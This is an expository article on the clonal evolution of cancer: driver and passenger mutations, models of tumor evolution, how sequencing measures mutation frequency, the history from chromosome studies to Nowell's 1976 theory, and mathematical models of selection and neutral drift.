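# Clonal Evolution of Cancer and Branched Heterogeneity Within Tumors

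## How a population of tumor cells can evolve

Clonal evolution is the process by which a tumor that starts from one cell becomes a population of related cells with different mutations. The pathologist Peter Nowell proposed in 1976 that tumors evolve over years through mutation and natural selection, and cancer biologists have largely adopted the idea. Researchers still dispute how much of the variety inside a tumor comes from selection. Some differences among cancer cells make a lineage grow faster, but many have no effect, and it is hard to tell from a tissue sample which are which.

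### Mutations, clones and chance

A cell copies its DNA before it divides, and some copying errors escape repair. Tobacco smoke, ultraviolet light and other outside agents add more damage. Such a change in a body cell is a somatic mutation, which the cell's descendants inherit but the person's children do not. The mix of causes varies widely between cancers. Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025), in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, cite estimates that ultraviolet light drives more than 80% of the mutation process in melanoma, a skin cancer, while causes internal to the cell drive more than 95% of it in glioma, a brain tumor.

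A clone is all the cells descended from one ancestral cell. A whole tumor is therefore a clone, and its cells share the founding cell's mutations. Each later mutation arises in a single tumor cell and passes only to that cell's descendants. A subclone is a lineage whose cells share mutations that the rest of the tumor lacks. Intratumor heterogeneity consists of the genetic or other heritable differences among the cancer cells of one tumor.

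A driver mutation makes its lineage grow or survive better than its neighbors. A passenger mutation gives no such advantage and spreads only because its lineage does. *Clonal evolution in cancer* (Greaves and Maley, 2012) reports that a single cancer can contain anywhere from 10 or 20 to hundreds of thousands of mutations, the great majority of them passengers. Researchers can use passengers to identify related cells, since cells that share many of them almost certainly share an ancestor.

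Fitness is the net growth rate of a cell lineage in its current surroundings. *A unified simulation model for understanding the diversity of cancer evolution* cites a measurement in the small intestine of mice, where a mutation in the growth gene K-ras shortened the cell cycle from 24 hours to 15. If no cells died, a lineage would double ten times in ten days at the old rate and sixteen times at the new one, producing 64 times as many descendants. A mutation's effect on fitness depends on the cell's surroundings and its other mutations. Many mutations harm a cell's lineage because they trigger the self-destruct program of the gene TP53, but the cell can survive them once TP53 fails. Fitness also differs from malignancy. Laplane and colleagues point to mutations in the gene NOTCH1 that may help a clone spread through the esophagus while holding back its progression to cancer.

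Fitness determines only the average outcome. Two equally fit lineages will differ in size if one happens to lose more cells early on. This change in frequency by chance alone is called genetic drift, and it matters most when there are few cells. A new driver mutation begins in one cell and is lost if that cell dies before dividing. Turajlic, Sottoriva and colleagues (2019), in *Resolving genetic heterogeneity in cancer*, note that chance can dominate the fate of even a strongly favored mutation in a small population, whereas a large subclone follows a more predictable course.

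### The conditions of natural selection

Natural selection requires that the members of a population vary, that their offspring inherit this variation, and that the variation affects survival or reproduction. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the classic statement of these conditions, and *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* explains how they apply to body cells.

Mutations create variation among tumor cells. Dividing cells pass on these mutations, along with some epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. According to Greaves and Maley, cancer cells can double in one or two days, yet tumors usually take 60 to 200 days to double. The vast majority of cancer cells must therefore die before they divide, so a lineage whose cells die slightly less often can outgrow the others. Scarce space and nutrients intensify this competition, but selection can occur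 without scarcity.

*Cancer cell lines show high heritability for motility but not generation time* describes the heritability of cancer-cell traits as a reasonable assumption that researchers have rarely tested directly. The study found that motility was highly heritable but that generation time, which bears more directly on fitness, was not. This does not rule out selection, because a lineage can also gain on its neighbors through better survival. However, a visible difference between two cancer cells may not be heritable, in which case selection cannot act on it.

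Philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that some populations are more typical cases of Darwinian evolution than others. Pierre-Luc Germain, also a philosopher of biology, places the cells of a body among the populations that meet the minimum requirements but are not typical cases. Selection can therefore act in a tumor, but how strongly it acts has to be determined from evidence. Turajlic and colleagues add that selection does not have to act all the time, because it depends on surroundings in which some lineages do better than others, while mutation and drift continue wherever cells divide.

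### One tumor, four histories

In a hypothetical tumor, the founding cell carries a driver mutation, A, and several hundred passenger mutations. Two more drivers, B and C, can arise among that cell's descendants.

In **linear evolution**, one cell with mutation A also gains mutation B, and its descendants outgrow and eventually replace all the other cancer cells. This is called a selective sweep. Later, a cell in the new population gains mutation C, and its descendants take over in the same way. At diagnosis, every cancer cell carries A, B and C.

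Greaves and Maley point out that a sweep can finish only if it does so before the next driver appears. Suppose that C arises in a different A cell while the B lineage is still spreading. Both lineages expand, and each limits the other's spread, which is called clonal interference. At diagnosis, 40% of the cancer cells carry A and B, 35% carry A and C, and 25% have only A. This pattern, in which several subclones diverge from a common ancestor and coexist, is called **branched evolution**.

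In **neutral evolution**, the founding cell has all three drivers from the start. Mutations continue to accumulate, but none of them changes fitness. A passenger that arises in one of the first two cells will end up in about half of the tumor, and one that arises in one of the first four cells in about a quarter, although random cell death can shift these fractions. The tumor therefore contains subclones of very different sizes, and the large ones grew large because they started early or by chance.

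In **punctuated evolution**, many changes occur in one or a few short bursts. In the invented tumor, a chromosome of an A cell shatters during a faulty division, and the cell's repair machinery joins the pieces in the wrong order, an event called chromothripsis. The surviving cell has gained B and C at once, along with dozens of other rearrangements. Its descendants take over and then change little for years. Gradual evolution can also look sudden in samples. Turajlic and colleagues describe how a lineage might adapt step by step in a small, isolated niche that a sample would probably miss, and then spread rapidly through the rest of the population.

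### Shape, cause and pace

The linear, branched, neutral and punctuated models do not all describe the same aspect of tumor evolution, although *Tumor evolution* (Davis, Gao and Navin, 2017) and much of the literature present them as competing models. "Linear" and "branched" describe the shape of a tumor's family tree. "Neutral" refers to the cause of that shape, and means that the subclones do not differ in fitness. "Punctuated" describes the pace at which changes arrive.

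A tree can therefore be both branched and neutral, as in the neutral history of the invented tumor. Turajlic and colleagues even write that "evolution is always branched", because division and mutation split lineages whether or not any of them is fitter. Selection then lets some branches expand at the expense of others. *Multiscale heterogeneity in gastric adenocarcinoma evolution is an obstacle to precision medicine* likewise classifies neutral evolution as an extreme case of branching.

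The same caution applies to a tree without visible side branches. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Phylogenetic and phylodynamic approaches to understanding the evolution of non-small cell lung cancer*, observe that in a small enough population, one mutation after another can reach every cell by drift, which looks like a series of selective sweeps. Turajlic and colleagues think most findings of linear evolution are likely to be false, because limited sampling and sequencing would have missed the side branches.

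The pace of evolution is also a separate matter, since a burst of chromosome damage can produce a very fit founder whose descendants then diversify neutrally. A tumor may also switch between neutral evolution and selection. *Genetic and Non-Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cancer Evolution* suggests that a young tumor with little competition for space could evolve neutrally, and that selection could take hold once the population grows and resources run short. A branched shape alone does not establish that drivers keep the branches alive, though Li and colleagues point out that cancer researchers often assume this when they use the term "branching".

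### How sequencing measures a mutation's frequency

Most of the evidence comes from bulk sequencing, in which a laboratory extracts DNA from many cells together. A sequencing machine produces short stretches of sequence, called reads, and a computer matches each read to its place in the genome. The variant allele frequency (VAF) of a mutation is the share of reads at its position that carry the mutation rather than the normal letter.

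Human cells are normally diploid, with two copies of each chromosome (the sex chromosomes in men are an exception), and a new mutation usually falls on only one copy. A sample of 100 diploid cancer cells, with no other cells mixed in, has 200 copies of the relevant position. If every cell has the mutation, 100 of the 200 copies carry it and the VAF is 0.5. If 40% of the cells have it, as with driver B in the branched tumor, the VAF is 40/200, or 0.2.

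Real samples also contain blood vessels, immune cells and other normal tissue. The fraction of cells that are cancer cells is the sample's purity. If the sample contains 100 normal cells as well as the 100 cancer cells, its purity is 50%. The 40 mutated copies are then 40 out of 400, so the VAF drops to 0.1 even though the tumor has not changed. Researchers want to know the cancer cell fraction, the share of cancer cells that carry the mutation, which is 0.4 in both cases.

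The general relation, which *Persistent mutation burden drives sustained anti-tumor immune responses* states in equivalent form, is

VAF = (m × f × p) / (p × n + 2 × (1 − p))

where f is the cancer cell fraction, p the purity, n the number of copies of that position in a cancer cell, and m the number of those copies that carry the mutation. The 2 stands for the two copies in a normal cell. With m = 1, f = 0.4, p = 0.5 and n = 2, the formula gives 0.2/2 = 0.1, as before.

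The copy number n matters because tumors often gain and lose pieces of chromosomes. *Principles of reconstructing the subclonal architecture of cancers*, by Dentro, Wedge and Van Loo, gives the example of a sample with 80% purity. A mutation in every cancer cell has an expected VAF of 0.4 where the cells are diploid. If the cells have three copies and two of those copies carry the mutation, because it arose before the extra copy did, the expected VAF is 0.57. By the same formula, a mutation on only one of the three copies has an expected VAF of 0.29. All of these mutations have a cancer cell fraction of 1, but sorting them by VAF alone would suggest three groups of cells.

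Errors in copy number can make a tumor appear to have subclones that don't exist. If a tumor has doubled its whole genome and the analysis wrongly treats it as diploid, a mutation on one of four copies in every cancer cell will seem to be present in only half of them. Estimates based on few reads are also imprecise. With 20 reads at a diploid position and 50% purity, going from three mutant reads to four raises the estimated cancer cell fraction from 0.6 to 0.8. With 80 reads, one more mutant read raises it by only 0.05. Analysts therefore look for clusters of many mutations with similar cancer cell fractions and treat each cluster as a possible subclone.

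Even exact cancer cell fractions are not always enough to determine how a tumor branched, because bulk extraction mixes the DNA of all the cells and loses the information about which mutations were in the same cell. In the branched tumor, B has a cancer cell fraction of 0.4 and C has a fraction of 0.35. These fractions are consistent with B and C being on separate branches, but they are equally consistent with C having arisen within the B lineage.

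A new mutation starts in one cell, so the later it arises, the smaller the share of the tumor's cells that carry it. Turajlic and colleagues calculate that after seven doublings of the population, new mutations are too rare to detect at 100 reads per position. At 1,000 reads, the limit is ten doublings. A tumor of a billion cells has gone through at least thirty doublings, so bulk sequencing detects mainly its early mutations unless selection or chance has enlarged a later lineage.

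### Why the pattern matters to a patient

Suppose a doctor takes one needle biopsy from the branched tumor, in an area occupied by B cells. Every cancer cell in the sample carries B, so the mutation seems to be present throughout the tumor, while C does not appear. Turajlic and colleagues call this a clonal illusion. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer Heterogeneity and Cancer Cell Plasticity*, regard such spatial differences as a fundamental challenge to choosing treatment from a single biopsy. Samples from different dates would also help, but Davis and colleagues note that these are difficult to collect, so most studies infer a tumor's past from samples taken at a single time.

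If the error leads the doctor to prescribe a drug against B, the drug will act on at most 40% of the cancer cells, whereas a drug against A could reach them all. Turajlic and colleagues cite a trial of drugs that block FGFR, a family of growth-signal receptors. The patients who responded had extra copies of an FGFR gene throughout the tumor, while those who did not respond had them only in subclones. Even a drug whose target is in every cancer cell may fail, because a small subclone that resists it may exist before the first dose.

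A uniform tumor can be aggressive. Turajlic and colleagues report that clear cell kidney tumors that acquired their chromosome damage early and varied little afterward grew faster, spread sooner and had worse outcomes than those that evolved gradually into many subclones.

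## Chromosome studies and Nowell's 1976 theory

Before DNA sequencing, researchers followed a tumor's lineages by looking at its chromosomes under a microscope. They could count chromosomes only in dividing cells, where the chromosomes condense into separate bodies. The number and shapes of a cell's chromosomes make up its karyotype. A cell that has gained or lost individual chromosomes is aneuploid. A marker chromosome is an abnormally shaped chromosome that researchers can use to identify a lineage.

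### Stemlines in transplanted tumors

In the early 1950s, Sajiro Makino in Japan, Albert Levan in Sweden and Theodore Hauschka in the United States studied ascites tumors of rats and mice. The cells of these tumors float in fluid in the belly, so a researcher can transfer a tumor between animals by injection. Most of the dividing cells in each tumor had the same abnormal karyotype. The researchers called these cells the tumor's stemline and took them to be the source of its growth. *Cell Division in an Ascites Tumour in vitro* (Roberts and Trevan, 1960) describes such a tumor as one or more stemlines plus a varying proportion of cells with unbalanced chromosomes.

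Some researchers doubted that stemlines existed. H. Sato had grown a rat tumor from a single cell and found no clear difference between its chromosomes and those of the original tumor. Kanô (1954), in *Experiments on Single-Cell Inoculation with the Hirosaki Sarcoma*, repeated the test on a rat tumor with five coexisting stemlines, whose cells had one, two, three, four and five very large V-shaped chromosomes respectively. Kanô injected one cell into each of 51 rats, and four of them developed tumors. Two of the new tumors consisted mainly of cells with two of the large chromosomes, and the other two mainly of cells with three. A single cell could therefore found a tumor and pass its karyotype on to most of its descendants. In the original tumor, the proportions of the five types changed considerably between the 22nd and 73rd transfers. Either selection or drift could have caused this change.

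A stemline could also change. Makino (1957), in *Cytological Studies of Tumors, XX*, followed one rat tumor through more than 250 transfers. A normal rat cell has 42 chromosomes. The typical tumor cell had about 75 in the first few transfers, 67 by the 30th to 50th, and 60 from about the 100th onward. The rats also died sooner, surviving an average of 11.5 days over the first 100 transfers, 9.4 over the next 100 and 8.6 over the last 50. The chromosome number had settled at 60 before the last decline in survival, so something other than a change in chromosome number must have contributed to it.

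The best early evidence for selection came from transplanting a mouse tumor into hamsters. In *Chromosome Studies in Ehrlich Mouse Ascites Cancer after Heterologous Transplantation through Hamsters*, Ising reports that the tumor's stemline dropped from 79 or 80 chromosomes to 76 when it grew in a series of hamsters, and from 80 to 76 or 77 in two repeats. The tumor kept its original number as long as it stayed in mice. Drift would be unlikely to produce nearly the same loss three times, so the hamster's body probably favored cells with fewer chromosomes, unless it caused the losses directly.

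### Progression in mice

The British pathologist Leslie Foulds studied the behavior of tumors rather than their chromosomes. *Mammary Tumours in Hybrid Mice* (Foulds, 1949) describes 655 mammary growths in 275 mice, most of which had one pregnancy after another. Most of the tumors grew during pregnancy, shrank after the birth and returned with the next pregnancy. Many later changed abruptly and grew steadily whether or not the mouse was pregnant. In one mouse, three tumors grew almost in step until a litter was born, after which two disappeared and the third kept growing. All three had been exposed to the same hormones, so the third tumor itself must have changed.

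Foulds used the term "progression" for such irreversible changes in quality, as distinct from growth in size. A tumor's response to pregnancy and its underlying growth rate could change independently. *The Life and Progression of Induced Skin Tumors in Mice* reports that the growth rate and form of chemically induced skin tumors could also change independently. It adds that gradual change is hard to interpret, because a tumor as a whole will seem to change gradually if only part of it progresses and then overgrows the rest.

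Foulds measured the tumors from outside with calipers, so he could not tell whether all their cells had changed or one lineage had replaced the others. Other researchers soon favored the second explanation. Thirteen years before Nowell's article, Roberts (1963) wrote in *A Pattern of Change in Tumour-cell Populations in vivo* that the mechanism of progression most often demonstrated was variation among the cells followed by Darwinian selection.

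### The case for a single founding cell

In *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations*, Nowell acknowledged that his model drew on earlier ones. He thought researchers had paid too little attention to how a tumor's cells change after the first one becomes abnormal, and to the genetic instability that makes those changes possible. He began with three kinds of evidence that most tumors descend from a single cell.

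The first line of evidence that tumors are clonal came from chromosome studies. In many tumors, every cell examined had the same abnormal karyotype. In tumors with several karyotypes, the cells often shared marker chromosomes, which suggested a common ancestor.

The second came from glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase (G6PD), an enzyme whose gene lies on the X chromosome. Women have two X chromosomes, and early in development each cell permanently switches off one of them. If a woman is heterozygous for the gene, meaning she inherited two different forms of it, her normal tissues are a mixture of cells that make one form and cells that make the other. Her tumors typically contained only one form. If a tumor had grown from two randomly chosen cells, both would make the same form half the time. With five founding cells, the chance falls to one in 16. A single tumor with only one form is therefore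 weak evidence that tumors grow from one cell, but a consistent result across many tumors is strong evidence. It is weaker if neighboring cells tend to have the same X chromosome switched off, since several neighbors could then found a tumor with only one form.

The third kind of evidence came from tumors of plasma cells, the immune cells that make antibodies. Different clones of plasma cells make different antibodies, or immunoglobulins, but a single tumor almost always made just one.

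A tumor could still have begun with several cells and later lost all but one of their lineages, and Nowell allowed for that possibility. He wrote that a carcinogen might alter many cells in a tissue, but the tumor that eventually becomes visible usually descends from one of them, or at most a very few. He also named exceptions, chiefly growths caused by viruses, such as genital warts, and tumors with a strong inherited component.

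### Nowell's diagram

Nowell summarized his theory in a diagram that begins with a normal cell, N. Some change, perhaps due to a carcinogen, turns it into the first tumor cell, T1. Nowell gave this cell 46 chromosomes, the normal human number, because he thought the first step was usually invisible under a microscope. T1 grows better than the normal cells around it, so its descendants multiply.

These descendants are genetically unstable and produce variants, T2 to T6, distinguished in the diagram by their chromosome numbers. Most variants die because their metabolism is defective or the immune system destroys them, as happens to T3. Occasionally a variant has a further advantage. T2, with 47 chromosomes, outgrows the T1 cells and becomes the main population until a still fitter variant, T4, arises. The sequence ends with T6, the aneuploid population of a fully developed cancer. As the chromosomes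 change, the tumor also loses the specialized features of its original tissue, invades, spreads and becomes resistant to treatment.

The diagram therefore mainly shows a succession, the pattern now called linear evolution. The text leaves more room for branching, since it describes tumors in which several related subpopulations coexist. However, by "divergence" Nowell meant that separate tumors evolve differently under different local conditions. Greaves and Maley trace the classical model of successive sweeps to his article, but they also say he envisioned complex, branching tumor histories.

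The diagram doesn't include neutral variants. Each variant either dies out because of a disadvantage or spreads because of an advantage, so the diagram treats every dominant subline as a product of selection. In a note, Nowell defined "mutant" loosely, so that selection could act on inherited changes in gene regulation as well as on mutations and rearranged chromosomes.

Nowell considered several possible explanations for the instability. An early change might activate a gene that makes cells distribute their chromosomes unevenly when they divide. Inherited disorders such as Bloom's syndrome, in which chromosomes break easily and tumors are more common, made this plausible. The original carcinogen might also remain in the body, as radium does in bone, and keep causing damage. Finally, poor blood supply in parts of a fast-growing tumor might cause errors in cell division, since a shortage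 of a single amino acid can increase such errors in cell cultures. He did not think any of these had been established for most tumors.

### Evidence from a leukemia and from rat sarcomas

Nowell's best human example was chronic granulocytic leukemia, now called chronic myeloid leukemia. In 85% to 90% of typical cases, the cells carry the Philadelphia chromosome, an abnormal chromosome created when two chromosomes exchange pieces. Patients usually had several fairly mild years before the disease accelerated and killed them. The acceleration often coincided with the rise of a new main cell population that had abnormalities besides the original Philadelphia chromosome. These nearly always included a second Philadelphia chromosome, an extra chromosome 8 or an extra long arm of chromosome 17. But Nowell noted that an extra chromosome 8 also occurred in relatively benign blood disorders, which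 made its role hard to judge.

Nowell's most striking experimental example came from Felix Mitelman's study of connective-tissue tumors caused by the Rous virus in rats. As the number of chromosomes rose, the tumor cells lost their specialized features and made less collagen. In a number of the tumors that progressed, the cells gained an extra chromosome 7, then a 13, then a 12. This repeated order is better evidence for selection than the rise in number, because drift alone would not favor the same sequence in separate tumors. It is not conclusive, because some chromosomes may be more prone to errors than others.

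Most other studies had examined each tumor only once. They generally found more aneuploidy in more malignant tumors, but Nowell conceded that this correlation "does not, of course, prove causality". The extra chromosomes might be a by-product of malignancy. Some of his contemporaries thought that traits such as drug resistance arose through changes in gene activity, because resistant cells appeared more often than known mutation rates could explain. Nowell replied that those rates had been measured in normal cells and that tumor cells are less stable.

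*Is cancer progression caused by gradual or simultaneous acquisitions of new chromosomes?* later objected that if tumors gained chromosomes one by one, researchers should find stable intermediate sublines, and that the literature does not support their existence. But intermediates can be rare. Greaves and Maley cite a study of chronic lymphocytic leukemia, another blood cancer, that detected intermediate clones at frequencies below one in a thousand. Nowell also allowed for large jumps. He described tumors that first gain single chromosomes and then double the whole set, and sequencing has since revealed this doubling in many cancers.

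### What the theory implied for treatment

If all the cells of a tumor descend from one abnormal cell, they may still share that cell's first abnormality, perhaps a molecule on the cell surface. A treatment aimed at that feature could in principle destroy the whole clone. Nowell expected the feature to be hard to find in advanced cancers because of all the later changes, so he suggested looking for it in tumors with the fewest chromosome changes.

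Chronic myeloid leukemia supported Nowell's view. The drug imatinib blocks the abnormal protein that the Philadelphia chromosome produces, and Greaves and Maley say it succeeds because this one founding mutation probably drives the disease. They add that the same approach often fails once the leukemia reaches its final, genetically more complex phase.

Nowell was more pessimistic about advanced cancers. He predicted that each patient might need individual treatment, and that even this could fail because the tumor would keep producing resistant variants. Radiation and chemotherapy might speed up this process by causing mutations and weakening the immune system. He suggested removing as many tumor cells as possible with surgery, radiation and drugs, then destroying the rest with antibodies or immune cells directed at that particular tumor. He also considered forcing tumor cells to mature and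 stop dividing, which he thought more likely to work when their chromosomes were close to normal.

### Variety within tumors, 1977 to 2006

In 1977 Isaiah Fidler and Margaret Kripke tested whether the cells of one tumor differ in their ability to spread. They grew separate lines from single cells of a mouse melanoma, injected each line into the veins of mice, and counted the colonies that formed in the lungs. If the original cells had been alike and only chance had determined which ones settled in the lungs, the lines should have produced similar numbers of colonies. Instead the numbers differed greatly, and Fidler and Kripke concluded that highly metastatic cells had already existed in the original tumor. The injection bypassed the first stages of metastasis, in which cells leave the tumor and enter the blood. The experiment showed that the tumor's cells varied, but it did not show selection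 among them, because a cell that colonizes lungs well would not necessarily outgrow its neighbors in the original tumor.

By the early 1980s, researchers had found such variety in many animal tumors. In *Tumor heterogeneity* (1983), Heppner and Miller listed subpopulations that differed in karyotype, growth rate, ability to metastasize and response to drugs, but they considered much of the evidence for clonal subpopulations in human cancers still indirect. They also argued that one subpopulation can affect another's growth, spread or drug sensitivity, a point Heppner developed further in a 1984 review. Nowell's diagram implies that each dominant subline is fitter than the last. If subclones influence each other, however, a lineage's fitness depends on which others are present, and testing each one separately may not predict how the mixture will behave. Later experiments with mixed subclones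 examined this directly.

In 1990 Eric Fearon and Bert Vogelstein proposed that a benign colorectal growth, or adenoma, becomes a cancer as it accumulates changes in several genes. In their model, the changes typically began with losses on chromosome 5, followed by mutations in the growth gene *KRAS*, losses on chromosome 18, and losses on chromosome 17 that remove *TP53*. They stressed that the accumulation of changes mattered more than their exact order.

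The model assigned specific genes to the steps that Nowell had drawn as changes in chromosome number. It was based largely on comparing tumors at different stages in different patients, which cannot establish the history of any one tumor. For example, if 60% of small adenomas carry mutation X and 30% carry mutation Y, X usually seems to come first, but some tumors may still have acquired Y before X. An average sequence also leaves out subclones that branched off along the way. Greaves and Maley describe attempts to force complex tumor histories into a single line on such evidence as "probably misleading".

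In a study published in 2006, Carlo Maley and colleagues followed patients with Barrett's esophagus, a condition in which tissue resembling the lining of the intestine replaces the normal lining of the lower esophagus, and which occasionally leads to cancer. A dangerous clone might sweep through the tissue and make it more uniform, or the tissue might become more dangerous as different clones accumulated. The researchers found that greater diversity predicted cancer, even after they accounted for *TP53* damage and abnormal DNA content. This fits the idea that variety gives selection more to act on. But the result does not show that the clones they counted were competing, because a high mutation rate could cause both diversity and cancer, and neutral clones also add to diversity.

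### The cancer stem cell model

Cancer cells can also differ without having different mutations. According to the cancer stem cell model, only some of the cells in a tumor can renew themselves indefinitely. Their other descendants divide a limited number of times and then mature or die, much as stem cells in bone marrow produce short-lived blood cells. Two cells with the same DNA can therefore look different and respond differently to a drug. In its strict form, the model is a rival to clonal evolution because it attributes heterogeneity to stages of maturation rather than to diverging lineages.

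*Cancer stem cells*, a review of the idea's history, describes how Barry Pierce and colleagues in the 1960s isolated cells from a teratocarcinoma, a tumor of mixed tissues, and found that they could develop into mature tissue. The review also counts Makino among the idea's forerunners, but the stemline researchers used the term "stem cell" differently. Meek (1961), in *Deoxyribonucleic Acid Content of Mouse Ascites Tumour Cells in Interphase and Mitosis*, uses it for the majority of a tumor's cells, which share a karyotype or DNA content. In the later cancer stem cell model, the stem cells may be a small minority and need not differ genetically from the rest.

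To identify cancer stem cells, researchers transplant tumor cells into mice, often several times in succession, and see which ones can keep a tumor growing. When a cell fails to form a tumor, the reason is hard to determine. In Kanô's experiment, 47 of the 51 single cells produced no tumor. Kanô suspected that most had been damaged or lost during handling, though some might have lacked the ability to grow on their own. All four successes were in the strain of rat to which the original tumor was specially adapted. The result of a transplant therefore depends on the new host and the procedure as well as the cell.

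The clonal evolution and cancer stem cell models are compatible if stem cells mutate and compete. Greaves and Maley argue that selection acts mainly on cells capable of extensive self-renewal, since a mutation in a cell that soon stops dividing has no lasting descendants. They cite transplants of acute lymphoblastic leukemia in which several subclones from each patient's sample grew in mice, some more successfully than others. These results count against the strict view that all of a tumor's stem cells are genetically alike. Some subclones may also contain no stem cells and so die out on their own.

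Under the stem cell model, chance also plays a larger role in a tumor's history. If a billion-cell tumor depends on a few thousand self-renewing cells, its long-term evolution takes place among those cells, where genetic drift is stronger because the population is smaller.

### The limits of chromosome evidence

Nowell called chromosome studies "a relatively crude means of exploring genetic phenomena". A change of a single DNA letter does not alter a chromosome's visible shape, and about half of human acute leukemias had no visible chromosome abnormality. Such a leukemia could contain many subclones and still look uniform. Even visibly different lineages could have similar chromosome counts. Kanô's lines with two and three large V-shaped chromosomes overlapped in total number, so only these marker chromosomes distinguished them.

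Small samples also hid rare lineages. For one of the four tumors that grew from a single cell, Kanô classified 59 dividing cells. A random sample of that size has a 55% chance of missing a subclone that makes up 1% of the tumor. Cells that were not dividing could not be counted.

Markers could show that lineages were related, but often not which one came first. *Detailed cytogenetic study of a metastatic bronchial carcinoma* describes a lung cancer with one stemline and four less common sidelines. The pattern of the other chromosomes suggested that the stemline had probably arisen from one of the sidelines by losing marker material. The markers alone would ordinarily suggest the reverse, because all four sidelines carried markers that the stemline lacked. The most common lineage in a tumor is therefore not necessarily the oldest.

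A karyotype could not show whether a stemline had become common through selection or through an early start and luck. To tell which, researchers needed to know how large a lineage can become by chance alone, and they could not calculate that from chromosome counts.

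## Mathematical models: what selection, drift and space each predict

Mathematical models let researchers calculate how large a lineage can become by chance. A modeler assumes rates of cell division, death and mutation and works out the kind of tumor they would produce. A model can therefore show that a process is enough to produce a pattern seen in patients, but not that the process occurred in any of them.

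### The chance that a new lineage survives

In a birth-death process, each cell divides at rate b and dies at rate d, regardless of what other cells do. The population's net growth rate is r = b − d, so it grows on average if b is greater than d. *On measuring selection in cancer from subclonal mutation frequencies* (Bozic, Paterson and Waclaw, 2019) uses a division rate of 0.14 per day and a net growth rate of 0.01 per day for a moderately aggressive cancer, which implies a death rate of 0.13 per day. At these rates, a cell divides about once a week, but the tumor takes about 69 days to double.

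Let q be the probability that the lineage of a cell with a new mutation dies out. The cell's next event is death with probability d/(b + d) and division with probability b/(b + d). If it divides, both daughters' lineages must die out, which has probability q². Therefore

q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. The second applies when the population tends to grow, so the chance of survival is 1 − d/b. Ahmed, Foo and colleagues (2026) call this the classical formula in *The Site Frequency Spectrum in an Exponentially Growing Population with Selection*.

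In the tumor above, a lineage with a neutral mutation has a 7% chance of surviving. A driver mutation that lowers the death rate enough to raise net growth by 70% increases this chance only to 12%, so most lineages with even a strong driver die out.

Luck also affects the size of the lineages that survive. In the model of Bozic and her co-authors, a surviving lineage eventually grows exponentially, but its size at any later time depends partly on chance events early on. Among equally fit surviving lineages that start on the same day, one at the 90th percentile of size will eventually be about 22 times as large as one at the 10th percentile. A large difference in size between two subclones is therefore weak evidence that one is fitter.

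### How long a fitter subclone takes to dominate

Suppose that a tumor has N cells growing at rate r when one of them gains a driver that raises its lineage's growth rate by Δr. After time t, the ratio of mutant cells to original cells is

(1/N) × e^(Δr × t)

The mutant lineage makes up half the tumor when this ratio reaches 1, which takes a time of ln(N)/Δr.

If the mutant arises among a million cells and grows 10% faster, Δr is 0.1r and the takeover time is about 138/r. The original clone doubles every 0.69/r, so it doubles about 200 times before the mutant catches up. But the tumor grows from a million cells to a billion in only about 10 doublings. By then the mutant lineage has about 2,000 cells, far too few for bulk sequencing to detect.

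By contrast, a mutant that arises among 1,000 cells and grows twice as fast catches up after about 10 doublings of the original clone, when each lineage has about a million cells. When the tumor reaches a billion cells, the mutant lineage makes up 97% of it.

The formula slightly overstates the wait because lineages that survive tend to have grown faster than expected early on, by chance. In the moderately aggressive tumor, this shortens the wait from 200 doublings to about 160, which is still far too long.

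A bigger complication is that "10% faster" here refers to net growth. When most new cells die, net growth is the small difference between much larger birth and death rates. Reducing the death rate in the example from 0.13 to 0.123, a change of about 5%, raises net growth by 70%. If drivers with this effect arise at a rate of one per 100,000 cells per day, the first one whose lineage survives typically appears when the tumor has about 8,000 cells. With average luck, that lineage makes up half the tumor by the time there are about 300 million cells. A late subclone therefore rarely takes over a growing tumor unless its net growth is much faster, but a modest change in cell behavior may be enough to produce that difference.

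A driver that takes over a tumor spends little time at intermediate frequencies. Tung and Durrett (2021), in *Signatures of neutral evolution in exponentially growing tumors*, calculate that a clone with a net growth rate of 0.035 takes about 184 units of time to go from 20% to 80% of a tumor when its rival has a rate of 0.02. The rival doubles only about five times in that period.

Bozic and colleagues calculated the chance of finding a driver in this range for 10 billion combinations of growth rate, mutation rate, advantage and tumor size, and it was always below 60%. For a driver that raised the net growth of a moderately aggressive tumor by 30%, the chance was below 15% at all sizes up to a billion cells. The driver was usually either still rare or already in nearly every cell. But in their model of a tumor whose growth slows as it approaches a maximum size, the clones' shares stopped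 changing, so a driver could remain at an intermediate frequency. They note that continued cell turnover might still allow the fitter clone to replace the other.

### The neutral prediction

If no subclone is fitter than the others, a mutation's frequency depends mainly on when it arose. Williams, Werner and colleagues (2016) used this relationship in *Identification of neutral tumor evolution across cancer types* to predict how many mutations a neutral tumor should have at each frequency, and tested the prediction on patient data.

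The derivation begins with one diploid cell. Its descendants divide at rate λ, and β is the share of divisions that are effective, meaning that both daughters leave surviving lineages. The number of cells at time t is then

N(t) = e^(λβt)

Each division adds an average of μ mutations to each of the cell's two copies of the genome, or 2μ in all. A population of N cells therefore gains 2μλN mutations per unit of time. Adding these up from the founding cell until the population reaches N cells gives a total of

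(2μ/β) × (N − 1)

A mutation that arises when there are N cells begins in 1/N of them and keeps that share, because all lineages grow equally fast. It is on only one of two copies, so its variant allele frequency is f = 1/(2N). Every mutation with a frequency of at least f must have arisen before the population reached 1/(2f) cells. Substituting this number for N gives

M(f) = (μ/β) × (1/f − 2)

The 2 comes from the mutations present in every cancer cell, whose frequency in a pure diploid sample is fmax = 0.5. The general formula is therefore

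M(f) = (μ/β) × (1/f − 1/fmax)

Here M(f) is the expected number of subclonal mutations at frequency f or higher, and μ/β is the number of mutations per effective division for each copy of the genome. Plotting M(f) against 1/f gives a straight line with slope μ/β, so biologists call the formula the 1/f law.

For example, if μ/β is 20, the expected number of mutations with frequencies between 0.12 and 0.24 is 20 × (1/0.12 − 1/0.24), or about 83. Between 0.06 and 0.12 it is about 167, twice as many. *Catch my drift?* explains that each time the number of cells in a neutral population doubles, so does the number of branches in its family tree. Each new set of branches gains twice as many mutations as the previous set, and each of these mutations is half as common.

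Researchers often count only mutations with allele frequencies between 0.12 and 0.24. *The genomic road to invasion* explains that mutations above this range may be in every cancer cell, and those below it may be sequencing errors. According to the formula, the mutations in this range arose while the tumor grew from about two cells to about four, counting only cells whose lineages survived.

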